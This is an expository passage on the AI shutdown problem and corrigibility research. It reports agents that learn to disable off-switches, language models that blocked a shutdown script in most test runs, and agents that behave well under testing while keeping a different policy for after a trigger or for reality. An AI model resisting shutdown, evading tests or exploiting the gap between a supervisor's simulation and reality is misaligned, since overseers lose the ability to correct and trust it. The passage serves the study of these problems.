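However, ignoring overrides is not always desirable. In a second environment, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left an off-switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to disable it. In a third environment, the agent could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made its later moves erratic. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored this effect, as they had ignored the off-switch, while the other two avoided it. To get the right behaviour in both cases, designers must decide which changes to treat as overrides and which as part of the environment.

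An agent that does not resist an override may still act badly after it. Conrad and colleagues found this in their drones when they extended the modified-action model to agents with incomplete observations. After an interruption, the drones' memories held less usable information about the task.

### Newer proposals and a dispute

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts with a grid in which an agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables these requests. If designers let the agent refuse requests, it goes straight to its target and refuses. If they forbid refusal, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it returns to the tile to trigger more requests.

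Hudson lets the agent refuse without penalty but rewards it for accepting. The reward for each action is its predicted value assuming the agent will refuse, plus a small bonus if the agent is set to accept. The agent gets this bonus whether or not a request arrives, and it maximises only this immediate reward. Suppose going straight and refusing is worth 0.9, taking the detour is worth 0.8, and going straight and accepting is worth 0.5. Under Hudson's reward, going straight and accepting earns 0.9 plus the bonus, which is the most the agent can get.

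Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, this change does not reduce performance before the first request. The change worked in grid experiments, and similar instructions in a language model's prompt greatly reduced how often the model disguised its reasoning to avoid shutdown. But designers have to give the agent a real ability to refuse and trust the new reward to keep it from using that ability. The simple version also assumes that the agent would do better by refusing, so it is better suited to a trigger that hands control to a safe policy than to one that releases the preferred policy.

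In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) argues that no single reward can meet all the requirements Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button if the agent can tamper with its rewards. Nayebi's agent has five separate objectives, weighted so that the task reward can't outweigh deference to humans or access to the off-switch. If the agent has to learn these objectives, the probability of failure depends on how accurately it learns them.

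Another approach makes the agent neutral about how long it runs. In April 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to make each possible run length equally likely and to collect as many coins as they could within whichever length occurred. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this can waste any amount of reward. If delaying shutdown would raise the total from 1 coin to 100, a neutral agent delays only half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average.

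Thorstad also doubts that agents would resist shutdown as readily as the theory suggests. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome without a shutdown will reliably prevent the button press. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would do harm. Similarly, an operator who refuses to release an agent gives it a reason to lower its estimate of 1 for the switch, and if the estimate falls below 0.4, the agent will prefer to wait. Such evidence changes the agent's preference only if the agent cares about the harm. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is uncertain how best to satisfy people and concludes that it should drug them. It would still resist being turned off, because its designers defined satisfaction incorrectly.

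The experimental evidence is also disputed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that requesting the next problem would start a shutdown script. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, prevented the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad points out that the task was harmless, and that in another group's tests of three models, explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. The results show that models may block a trigger that interferes with their task, but not that they would block one to cause serious harm.

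Designers can also make the trigger inaccessible to the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. Even then, the agent may still be able to influence the person who decides whether to use them.

### Tests made before the trigger

Two switching policies with the same baseline and trigger produce each history up to the trigger with the same probability, however different their preferred policies are. A test that ends before the trigger can therefore show only how the baseline behaves. If the trigger fires in one test run in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 runs will never show the preferred policy. The formal definition of a switching policy covers agents whose designer chose the trigger as a safeguard, but it also covers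 an agent that could behave well until an event it chose itself.

Testers can set off the trigger deliberately and watch how the agent responds. This works only if the agent would respond the same way to the real event. In Langlois and Everitt's experiment, the evolution strategy learned to complete the task properly in the supervisor's simulation and exploit a flaw in reality, because the supervisor decided whether to intervene based only on the simulation.
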